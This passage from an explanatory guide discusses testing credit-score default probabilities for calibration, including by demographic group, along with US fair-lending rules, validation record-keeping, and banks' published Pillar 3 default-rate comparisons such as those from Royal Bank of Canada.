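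To get a single figure for the gap, the validator can add a group term to the calibration regression:

ln(odds of going bad) = a + b × ln(predicted odds of going bad) + c × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

With b fixed at 1, c is 0.55. At the same PD, the odds of going bad were therefore about 1.7 times as high in group B, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.2. The intercept a absorbs the effect of a bad year that affects both groups equally, so clustered defaults distort this comparison less than a test of the overall level. A recession that hits group B's employers harder would still raise c.

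### Missing race data and small samples

Calibration is hardest to test for the groups that matter most in fair-lending law. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with home loans as the main exception. To test calibration by race, a card or auto lender has to estimate each applicant's race, usually from their surname and neighborhood.

Errors in these estimates tend to hide miscalibration. Suppose a proxy labels 1,000 of the accounts in the 2% band as group B, but only 700 belong to it. The lender would find about 30 bads among the 1,000, rather than the 35 it would find if all of them were in group B, and the measured gap between the two groups would shrink by about a third. This assumes that the mislabeled borrowers are typical of their true group. If they are unusually safe or risky, the proxy can distort the gap in either direction.

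Splitting the sample also reduces the test's power. If a group makes up a tenth of the customers, the bank needs ten times as many accounts in total to test that group alone. At a PD of 1.5%, where detecting a 20% excess takes 11,000 accounts, the bank would need about 110,000.

### The Federal Reserve's 2007 study

Congress ordered a study of these questions in 2003. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) used credit records for about 300,000 people, drawn at random from the files of the credit bureau TransUnion. The researchers matched these records to Social Security records to get data on race, ethnicity, sex and age. They tested two commercial scores and a model they had built, comparing scores from June 2003 with repayment over the next 18 months.

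Average scores differed widely by race and ethnicity. On a scale where 50 is the middle of the population, one of the commercial scores averaged 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 54.8 for Asian people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. These gaps don't show whether the score is calibrated, because a score can predict default accurately for two groups with different default rates.

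At the same score, Black borrowers, single people and residents of lower-income or mostly minority neighborhoods defaulted more often than predicted, while Asian borrowers, married people and recent immigrants defaulted less often. Because of these calibration errors, a lender using one PD table for everyone would have set PDs too low for Black borrowers on average and too high for recent immigrants.

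The errors for Black borrowers were in their favor, at least in the sense that the scores did not overstate their risk. They therefore do not necessarily contradict the headline conclusion, which KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007) relayed as a finding that the models "are not biased against any particular demographic group". The researchers also checked whether any variable predicted default mainly by standing in for race. In a follow-up paper, *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2012), Avery, Brevoort and Canner found no evidence of this for race or sex. They found a limited effect for age, with credit-history variables lowering the scores of older people and raising those of the young.

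*Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, a journal article by the study's economists, summarized the study, and Calvin Bradford responded with a commentary on its flaws. The study is also nearly twenty years old, and its outcomes come from a period of easy credit, so a bank shouldn't assume that the same errors apply to its own score today.

Noise in the scores may explain part of the pattern. Suppose two borrowers have the same score but come from groups with average default rates of 3% and 9%. Part of each score reflects luck, such as a single missed bill, so the best estimate of each borrower's risk is somewhat closer to their group's average than the score implies. The group with more defaults will tend to default more often than predicted at every score, even if no variable in the model is unfair.

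### Thin files

Noise is greatest for people with thin credit files, meaning few accounts or a short history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used scores were roughly 5% to 10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers. They traced most of this gap to sparse data in the files rather than to how the models used the data. In their model of the US mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone removed about half the disparity in approval rates.

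*Credit Scores: Performance and Equity* (2024), by Albanesi and Vamossy, gives more reason to expect gains from better modeling. Their machine-learning model predicted default better than a standard credit score, and the gains were notable for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because the model handled poor data better. The two papers differ on how much a better model can help, and a bank can test this for its own thin-file customers by comparing how well different models predict default on later loans.

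A calibration test can miss a score's failure to separate safe borrowers from risky ones within a group. If half of 1,000 thin-file borrowers have a true PD of 2% and the other half 10%, a score that doesn't separate them gives everyone 6%. The bank expects 60 defaults and gets 60, so the calibration is perfect. But a bank that declines anyone above 5% turns away all 500 safe borrowers, who would have been approved if their files had been thicker. The validator should therefore report a ranking measure for each group next to the calibration results.

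### Calibration and equal error rates

Some fairness tests compare error rates instead, such as the share of each group's good borrowers that a lender declines. These tests usually conflict with calibration. In the next example, the PDs are exactly right for both groups, and the lender declines everyone with a PD of 20%. The last three rows show how the declined borrowers would have turned out.

| | Group C | Group D |
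|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a PD of 2% | 900 | 600 |
| Borrowers with a PD of 20% | 100 | 400 |
| Bads | 38 | 92 |
| Share of good borrowers declined | 8% | 35% |
| Share of bad borrowers approved | 47% | 13% |

A good borrower in group D is four times as likely to be declined, although the score means the same thing in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

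share of goods declined = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × share of bads declined

Here p is the group's bad rate and v is the share of declined borrowers who would have gone bad. In the example, v is 20% for both groups. If two groups have the same v and the same share of bads declined but different values of p, the share of goods declined must also differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for good borrowers in both groups, and the same average score for bad ones. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal default rates.

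A validator has to choose between testing calibration within groups and testing for equal error rates, and should base the choice on how the probabilities of default (PDs) are used. PDs used to set prices or reserves need to be calibrated within each group. Unequal error rates do not show that those PDs are wrong, and equalizing the error rates would usually mean giving up calibration or using a different cutoff for each group. Error rates are also harder to measure, because they depend on whether declined applicants would have repaid.

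### The 1997 bulletin and the limits on repairs

A bank can correct a calibration error in one sales channel by giving each channel its own PD table, but it can't do the same for racial groups. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC wrote that splitting the population into separate scorecards by race, or by any other prohibited basis except age, was illegal whether or not the bank had validated the system. The OCC extended this to close proxies, so a separate scorecard for people who mainly speak Spanish, for example, would draw scrutiny as a proxy for national origin. Under the exception for age, a bank could use one scorecard for young applicants and another for everyone else.

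The same half of the bulletin dealt with disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The OCC would accept a variable as justified if it was statistically related to loan performance and had an understandable relationship to an applicant's creditworthiness. It told banks to avoid variables that contributed little to the score but put a protected group at a statistically significant disadvantage. This guidance concerned individual variables, and the OCC did not ask banks to test calibration by group.

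The OCC did not mention fair lending when it announced that it was rescinding the bulletin. The ban on scoring by race remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A bank that finds a calibration error for a racial group can still look for missing information that explains it, such as rent payments or income stability, and refit the model for all borrowers.

### Disparate impact under federal law

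In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published findings from its examinations of credit scoring models in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights*. Some card lenders' models, a few with more than a thousand input variables, had produced disproportionately negative results for Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and pricing. Examiners used open-source software to build alternative models that reduced the disparities with comparable accuracy. The bureau told lenders to look for such alternatives themselves. Because the findings concerned approvals and pricing, they do not show whether the PDs were calibrated.

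The bureau has since rejected the legal theory behind them. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and added a statement that the act does not provide for it. The bureau also deleted from the official commentary a warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under that test. The changes took effect on July 21.

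Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the use of a neutral factor as a deliberate proxy for race. Disparate-impact claims also remain available for home loans, because the Supreme Court recognized them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them.

The dispute is largely about wording. The CFPB argued that the act has no phrase about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report expressly allowed courts to look at effects, and that the Ninth Circuit had upheld such claims. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* accuses the bureau of discarding 50 years of consistent authority.

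Courts will decide whether the changes stand. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) presents the plaintiffs' case. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. A lender that discards its fair-lending analysis now would have little evidence to give a court if the old rule returned.

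### State enforcement

States can still bring disparate-impact cases under their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that a variable based on the average loan default rate at an applicant's college disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

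New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association claims the rule lets challengers rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, does not require them to show a statistically meaningful gap, and makes lenders prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

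Group calibration bears on the lender's defense in a case of this kind, but it would not settle the case, which starts from differences in approvals or prices. If a protected group defaults as often as the PDs predict, that is evidence that the lender's prices reflect risk. If the group defaults less often than predicted, the lender has been charging it for more risk than it poses.

### Should banks test by group?

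Supporters of disparate-impact analysis told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision, so regulators have to look at results. This is also a good argument for measuring errors by group, since a model with a thousand inputs can misestimate a group's risk without anyone intending it. But the test may not help the group it was meant to protect. In the Federal Reserve's data, fully correcting the predicted probabilities of default would have raised them for Black borrowers.

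Opponents worry about what lenders do with the results. The CFPB argued that the threat of liability pushes lenders to weigh race when they design their policies and deters them from trying new ones. Critics of the rule pointed out that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing so. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument against New Jersey and also objects to the cost of checking every underwriting and pricing practice. These objections apply mainly to changing a model because of its racial results. Measuring the results doesn't require a bank to treat any applicant differently, but it creates a record that a plaintiff might obtain.

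Some lenders want to keep testing anyway. Several supporters of the federal rule asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use proxies for race to check their compliance, partly because state law and the Fair Housing Act still apply to them. The bureau did not prohibit the practice, but it declined to give that confirmation, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

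A bank that is wary of using proxies for race can start by testing calibration for borrowers with thin credit files and for borrowers grouped by region or sales channel. It already has the data for these groups, and it can generally correct miscalibration in one of them with a separate probability of default (PD) table, provided that the group isn't a close proxy for a protected one.

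## How institutions document calibration testing

A validation file holds the records that let someone else check a model's test results and see how the bank responded to them. For a scoring model, the file begins with an entry in the bank's list of models and ends with the names of the people who accepted the result. Banks keep these files private and examiners' findings are confidential, so outsiders rely mainly on the default rates that some large banks publish under capital rules.

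### What the file holds

| Part of the file | Contents for a scoring model |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Version of the score and of its PD table, owner, products, restrictions, dates of the last and next validation |
| Statement of purpose | Every decision that uses the score, and whether it needs a ranking or a PD |
| Development evidence | Dates of the sample, definition of bad, outcome window, treatment of rejected applicants |
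| Test plan | Accounts, score bands, main test and pass mark, with the date of approval |
| Results | Expected and observed bads in each band and in total, with ranges |
| Limits of the data | Bands with few bads, missing outcomes, unusual economic conditions |
| Findings | What is wrong, how serious it is and the likely cause |
| Management's response | The action, the person responsible and the deadline |
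| Sign-off | Names, dates and any disagreement |

No US guidance prescribes this format, though most of the parts appear somewhere in the rescinded 2011 guidance.

The statement of purpose determines which tests the file needs. Suppose a bank approved a score in 2022 for setting a cutoff, and the validator tested only its ranking. In 2024 the pricing team starts setting interest rates from the PDs. The old file is still accurate, but it has no evidence for the new use. Under the 2026 guidance, it is sound practice to consider additional analysis of the new use and review the existing controls. The validator can do this only if someone updates the inventory when the pricing team starts using the score.

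The test plan needs a date nobody can alter later, such as the date of a committee paper. If the bank changes the pass mark afterwards, the file should keep both versions and the reason for the change. The file should also list every test the validator ran, including those left out of the summary. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the reported test was the planned one or was picked for its favourable result.

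The validator should keep a frozen copy of the account-level data behind the results (score, stored PD and outcome), together with the code. Banks often correct their records. If someone reruns the query two years later and finds 191 bads where the report has 185, the frozen copy will show which accounts changed.

### The 2011 and 2026 provisions on records

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC listed what a model inventory should contain and what makes a validation report effective. The current guidance has two sentences on inventories and two on documentation.

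| Subject | 2011 guidance (rescinded) | 2026 guidance (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Models in it | In use, under development or recently retired | In use or under development |
| Its contents | Purpose, products, inputs, outputs, restrictions, condition, last update, policy exceptions, people responsible, validation dates, how long the model should remain valid | Enough to understand the risks of each model and of all models together |
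| Level of documentation | Enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions | "Adequate" |
| Validation reports | Aspects reviewed, possible deficiencies in different conditions, need for adjustments, a clear executive summary | No mention |
| Tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions | A purpose of documentation | A purpose of documentation |
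| Internal audit | Checks the inventory, the records and whether validations were on time | Generally evaluates rigor and whether the bank follows its policies, if the bank gives audit a role |

The consulting firm Management Solutions concludes in its *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* that governance still relies on policies, controls, roles, inventory and documentation. The agencies' guidance does still cover these topics, but it now gives banks very little detail on what to write in an inventory entry, so the 2011 list remains the more useful template.

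The omission of retired models matters for calibration. Suppose a bank replaces a scorecard in January 2026. The accounts it approved with the old one in December 2025 won't finish a 12-month outcome window until December 2026. If the bank drops the old scorecard from its inventory immediately, nobody may remember to test its last PDs, even though the bank used them to set prices. A sensible rule is to keep the entry until the last outcome window closes.

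Under the 2011 guidance, if a variation of a model warranted its own validation, the bank was to list it as a separate model and cross-reference the two. For example, a score may have one PD table for branch customers and another for online customers. The score may rank both groups equally well while only one table is out of date, and a single entry marked "validated" would hide that.

Under the 2011 guidance, risk-control staff who found problems were to report them to the business and to senior management with a plan for corrective action, and they needed the authority to restrict a model's use. They could let a business use a model before its validation was complete, but only temporarily and with controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation. The Federal Reserve now notes that an urgent business need may justify such early use, and suggests informing the people affected and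 limiting or closely monitoring the model. It mentions no deadline, so the bank has to set one itself.

In 2011 the agencies recognized that people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and they told banks to provide incentives for doing so. This problem arises in calibration testing because the person who chose the outcome window remembers the reason, which then seems too obvious to record. When that person leaves, the bank may no longer know why the window was chosen.

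### A calibration entry for the five-band portfolio

An entry for the portfolio with 185 bads against 150 expected could look like the one below. The portfolio and the entry's dates, uses and decisions are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Card application scorecard, version 3, with PD table of June 2023 |
| Uses | Approval, interest rates and the annual loss forecast; not capital |
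| Development data | Accounts opened in 2021 and followed for 12 months |
| Test accounts | All 10,000 accounts opened from January to June 2025, with the PD stored at approval |
| Definition of bad | 90 or more days past due, bankrupt or charged off at any time in 12 months; frauds excluded, as in development |
| Closed accounts | Counted as good if they closed with nothing owing, as in development |
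| Plan | Approved December 10, 2024 |
| Main test | Portfolio bad rate against a pass mark of 2.0% |
| Basis of the pass mark | Forecast of 1.5%, plus 0.5 points that the pricing cushion can absorb (0.3% of balances, 60% loss on each bad account) |
| Decision rule | Pass if the whole 95% range is below 2.0%, fail if it is all above, otherwise unresolved |
| Result | 185 bads, or 1.85%, with a range of 1.6% to 2.1%: unresolved |
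| Expected bads, bands 1 to 5 | 20, 30, 40, 40, 20 |
| Observed bads, bands 1 to 5 | 24, 41, 52, 47, 21 |
| Other planned test | Calibration slope of 0.95, range 0.79 to 1.10: no sign of a changed slope |
| Limits | One year of outcomes; 200 accounts in band 5; no evidence below the cutoff |
| Finding | PDs were too low for this year's conditions. The data can't show whether they are too low in the long run |
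| Response | Raise the loss forecast to 185 bads per 10,000 until March 31, 2027. Leave interest rates unchanged. Test accounts opened from July to December 2025 in January 2027 |
| Person responsible | Head of card lending |
| Sign-off | Validator, September 14, 2026; model risk committee, September 28, 2026 |
| Disagreement | The head of card lending attributes the miss to the economy; the validator considers the cause unproven |

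The results table should include the number of accounts and the PD in each band, so that a reader can recompute the z statistic of 2.91 and compare it with the report. The reader can also test how the bank's choices, such as counting closed accounts as good, affect the result. If 2,000 of the accounts closed early, dropping them would have raised the bad rate to 2.3%, above the pass mark.

The entry also records the result separately from the decision, because an unresolved result does not determine what the bank should do. A cautious lender might have raised its interest rates at once, but this bank chose to protect its loss forecast and wait four months for more data. A later reader may disagree with that choice but can see what the committee knew when it decided.

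The executive summary can be much shorter. For example, it could read, "The score still ranks applicants well. Defaults were 23% above forecast, and we can't yet tell whether they have exceeded what our prices can absorb. We have raised the loss forecast and will test again in January." The 2011 guidance called for reports that people without a modeling background could understand and recommended ranges over single figures to avoid spurious precision, two aims that a statement like "The model performed within expectations" does not meet.

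### Royal Bank of Canada's published default rates

Banks that calculate capital from their own estimates of probability of default (PD) have to publish more than other lenders. The Basel framework's template CR9 lists estimated PDs alongside actual defaults for fixed PD ranges. Royal Bank of Canada completes this template in its *Pillar 3 Report* (2025).

The bank publishes counts of borrowers and defaults, from which a reader can work out default rates. For the year to October 31, 2025, they are:

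| Retail portfolio | Published average PD | Average PD without accounts already in default | Default rate over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and home-equity lines | 0.69% | 0.48% | 0.33% |
| Cards and other revolving credit | 2.59% | 2.05% | 2.09% |
| Small business | 3.11% | 2.43% | 1.81% |
| Other retail | 2.80% | 2.20% | 1.92% |

RBC's published average probabilities of default (PDs) include borrowers who have already defaulted, each with a PD of 100%. For cards, these borrowers raise the average by about a quarter, to 2.59%. Without them, the average PD almost exactly matched the observed default rate of 2.09%. A reader who compared the published average with that rate would wrongly conclude that RBC's PDs were too high.

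New borrowers can also distort the default rate, because the default counts include those who first borrowed and then defaulted within the year. Among small businesses with PDs from 2.5% to 10%, RBC reports 17,036 defaults, 11,490 of them by new borrowers. Dividing all the defaults by the 127,740 borrowers at the start of the year gives a default rate of 13.3%, against an average PD of 5.1%. Without the new borrowers, the rate is 4.3%.

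The averages also hide differences between bands. Here are the cards and other revolving credit:

| PD range | Average PD, October 2025 | Borrowers a year earlier | Defaults among them | Default rate | Long-run default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15% | 0.12% | 6,021,498 | 7,268 | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| 0.15% to 0.25% | 0.22% | 2,070,324 | 5,188 | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| 0.25% to 0.50% | 0.45% | 3,801,935 | 14,035 | 0.37% | 0.33% |
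| 0.50% to 0.75% | No borrowers | 1,112,899 | 0 | 0% | 0.43% |
| 0.75% to 2.5% | 1.49% | 2,225,665 | 60,298 | 2.71% | 1.42% |
| 2.5% to 10% | 4.78% | 1,199,524 | 73,677 | 6.14% | 3.58% |
| 10% and above | 33.70% | 608,193 | 195,858 | 32.20% | 33.33% |

The close match for the whole portfolio depends heavily on the riskiest range, which had under 4% of the borrowers and 55% of the defaults. In the 2.5% to 10% PD range, the default rate was 28% above the average PD. With more than a million borrowers, random variation in individual defaults can't explain a gap that large.

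If borrowers defaulted in 2025 at a higher rate than their estimated probability of default (PD), the PD could still be sound as a long-run estimate. RBC describes its PDs as long-run averages with a margin for error, and the average PD is above the long-run default rate in every range that still has borrowers. So 2025 may simply have been a bad year for these borrowers. But the same PDs would have been too low for a lender setting prices for 2025.

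In one row, RBC reports no defaults among 1.1 million borrowers with PDs of at least 0.5%, though a bank should expect more than 5,500. By July 2025 that range was empty, and the next one up had grown by about a million borrowers. Most likely, RBC moved a large group of accounts across the 0.75% line during the year and reported their defaults in the new range. If so, the default rate of 2.71% is misleading. Combining the two ranges gives 1.81%, which is still about a fifth above the PD of 1.49%.

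A bigger obstacle to treating these figures as a back-test is that RBC measures the PDs at the end of the year, after the defaults have happened. A bank that raised its PDs because of a bad year would publish the new PDs, not the old ones, next to the defaults that prompted the change. Similarly, if a bank withdraws a model before the reporting date, the table includes the defaults the model was meant to predict but not its forecasts. An outsider can get closer to a real back-test by comparing the PDs in the previous year's report with the defaults in this year's, though changes in the ranges will still make the comparison less precise.

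The template also can't show whether the underlying scorecards are calibrated. RBC uses credit scores as one of the main factors in sorting retail accounts into pools, and estimates a PD for each pool. A pool's PD could be accurate even if the score gave the wrong PD for every borrower in it, as long as the errors canceled out.

RBC describes its validation process only in outline. Developers compare outcomes with estimates every quarter, and an independent team reviews the parameters at least once a year. At the end of each validation, a model risk team writes a report on its scope, approach and findings. If outcomes exceed "predefined thresholds", the bank documents a review that may lead to recalibration. A committee and, where applicable, the regulator approve any recommended change. The description covers much of what a validation file contains, but it gives no figures for the thresholds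 or for how often outcomes exceeded them.

RBC reports that model updates, which include recalibrations, added C$3.8 billion to its risk-weighted assets in the quarter to July 2025 and removed C$0.2 billion in the following quarter. These figures give some indication of the scale of the changes, but they are net totals for the whole bank, so a large correction in one portfolio could offset one in another.

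### Disclosures in Britain, the European Union and the United States

British banks publish a similar comparison. NatWest Holdings Group's *2025 Pillar 3 Report* devotes eleven pages to back-testing PDs by type of exposure. The group's chief financial officer approved the report, but no external auditor checked it, and the rules did not require an audit. Disclosure instructions on the Bank of England's website also require UK banks to explain why their PDs differ from actual default rates. This may make the disclosures more useful than a table alone, because a reader can see whether the bank attributes the differences to the economy, its data or its model.

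For the European Union, the EBA's *Risk Parameters statistics by country of the counterparty for IRB banks* (2026) gives default rates and PDs for groups of banks. These are hard to use as evidence of calibration because the two figures can come from different numbers of observations. For one country's "other retail" loans at the end of 2025, the median default rate was 6.14%, from 13 observations, and the median PD was 2.38%, from 48. The weighted averages were much closer, at 5.18% and 4.51%. Even perfectly calibrated banks could show a gap if those that reported default rates had riskier customers than the rest.

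JPMorgan Chase's capital disclosures show how much a bank's required capital can depend on its models. At the end of 2025, the bank's risk-weighted assets included about $110 billion for the Apple Card transaction, which it expected to fall to about $30 billion once it had completed the necessary modeling steps. The bank must hold 11.5% of risk-weighted assets in the highest-quality capital, so an $80 billion reduction would lower that requirement by about $9.2 billion. Estimates of the probability of default (PD) account for only part of this, since the calculation also uses estimates of exposure and of the loss after default. But because models can reduce required capital by this much, a supervisor has good reason to want documentation that lets someone unfamiliar with them trace every estimate back to the data.

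JPMorgan Chase also breaks down changes in risk-weighted assets by cause. Model and data changes reduced its credit risk-weighted assets by $0.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Like RBC's figures, this amount shows the net effect of the changes on capital but not whether the earlier PDs were accurate.

In US securities filings, lenders report delinquencies and charge-offs to their investors, and issuers of publicly registered auto-loan securities provide data on individual loans, including credit scores and payment status. An analyst can use the loan data to calculate the default rate at each score, but can't compare it with the lender's forecast because the filings don't show the PD the lender assigned to that score when it made the loan. The loans in a securitization may also differ from those the lender kept.

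### Enforcement orders and evidence on practice

Public enforcement orders occasionally cite weak model risk management, but they contain little about credit scores. The best-known example is the OCC's consent order against JPMorgan Chase's main bank in January 2013, after the "London Whale" trading losses of more than $6 billion. The OCC found inadequate model risk management, among other failings. The order is evidence of how seriously supervisors can treat poor validation, but the models measured market risk, so it doesn't indicate how far a predicted PD may acceptably differ from the observed default rate.

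The losses came before the public order. Examiners deal with most weaknesses privately, so the absence of orders about scorecards doesn't mean that scorecards are well calibrated. The 2026 guidance limits supervisory criticism, which probably makes such orders even less likely. In an enforcement case, a thorough file could help the bank by showing that it had found the problem and acted, or help the regulator by showing that the bank had known about the problem for two years and done nothing.

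Supervisors traditionally inspect banks individually, which takes a lot of resources, lacks transparency and is hard to scale up, according to Esposito's (2026) summary of an EBA paper on systematic back-testing. The EBA's researchers instead tested 45 banks with the same method, which makes the results comparable but can't show why a particular PD estimate was inaccurate or whether anyone at the bank noticed.

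There is little public evidence on how US banks have changed their policies since April 2026. Law firms and consultants have compared the old and new guidance to identify what banks can now leave out of their files, but these comparisons don't show what banks have stopped recording. Banks may well keep their old templates for some time, because auditors and risk committees are used to them and rewriting a policy takes work. Banks' responses to the request for information that the OCC announced in April could provide the first broad account of what has changed, especially if the agencies ask for examples of validation reports from before and after that month.
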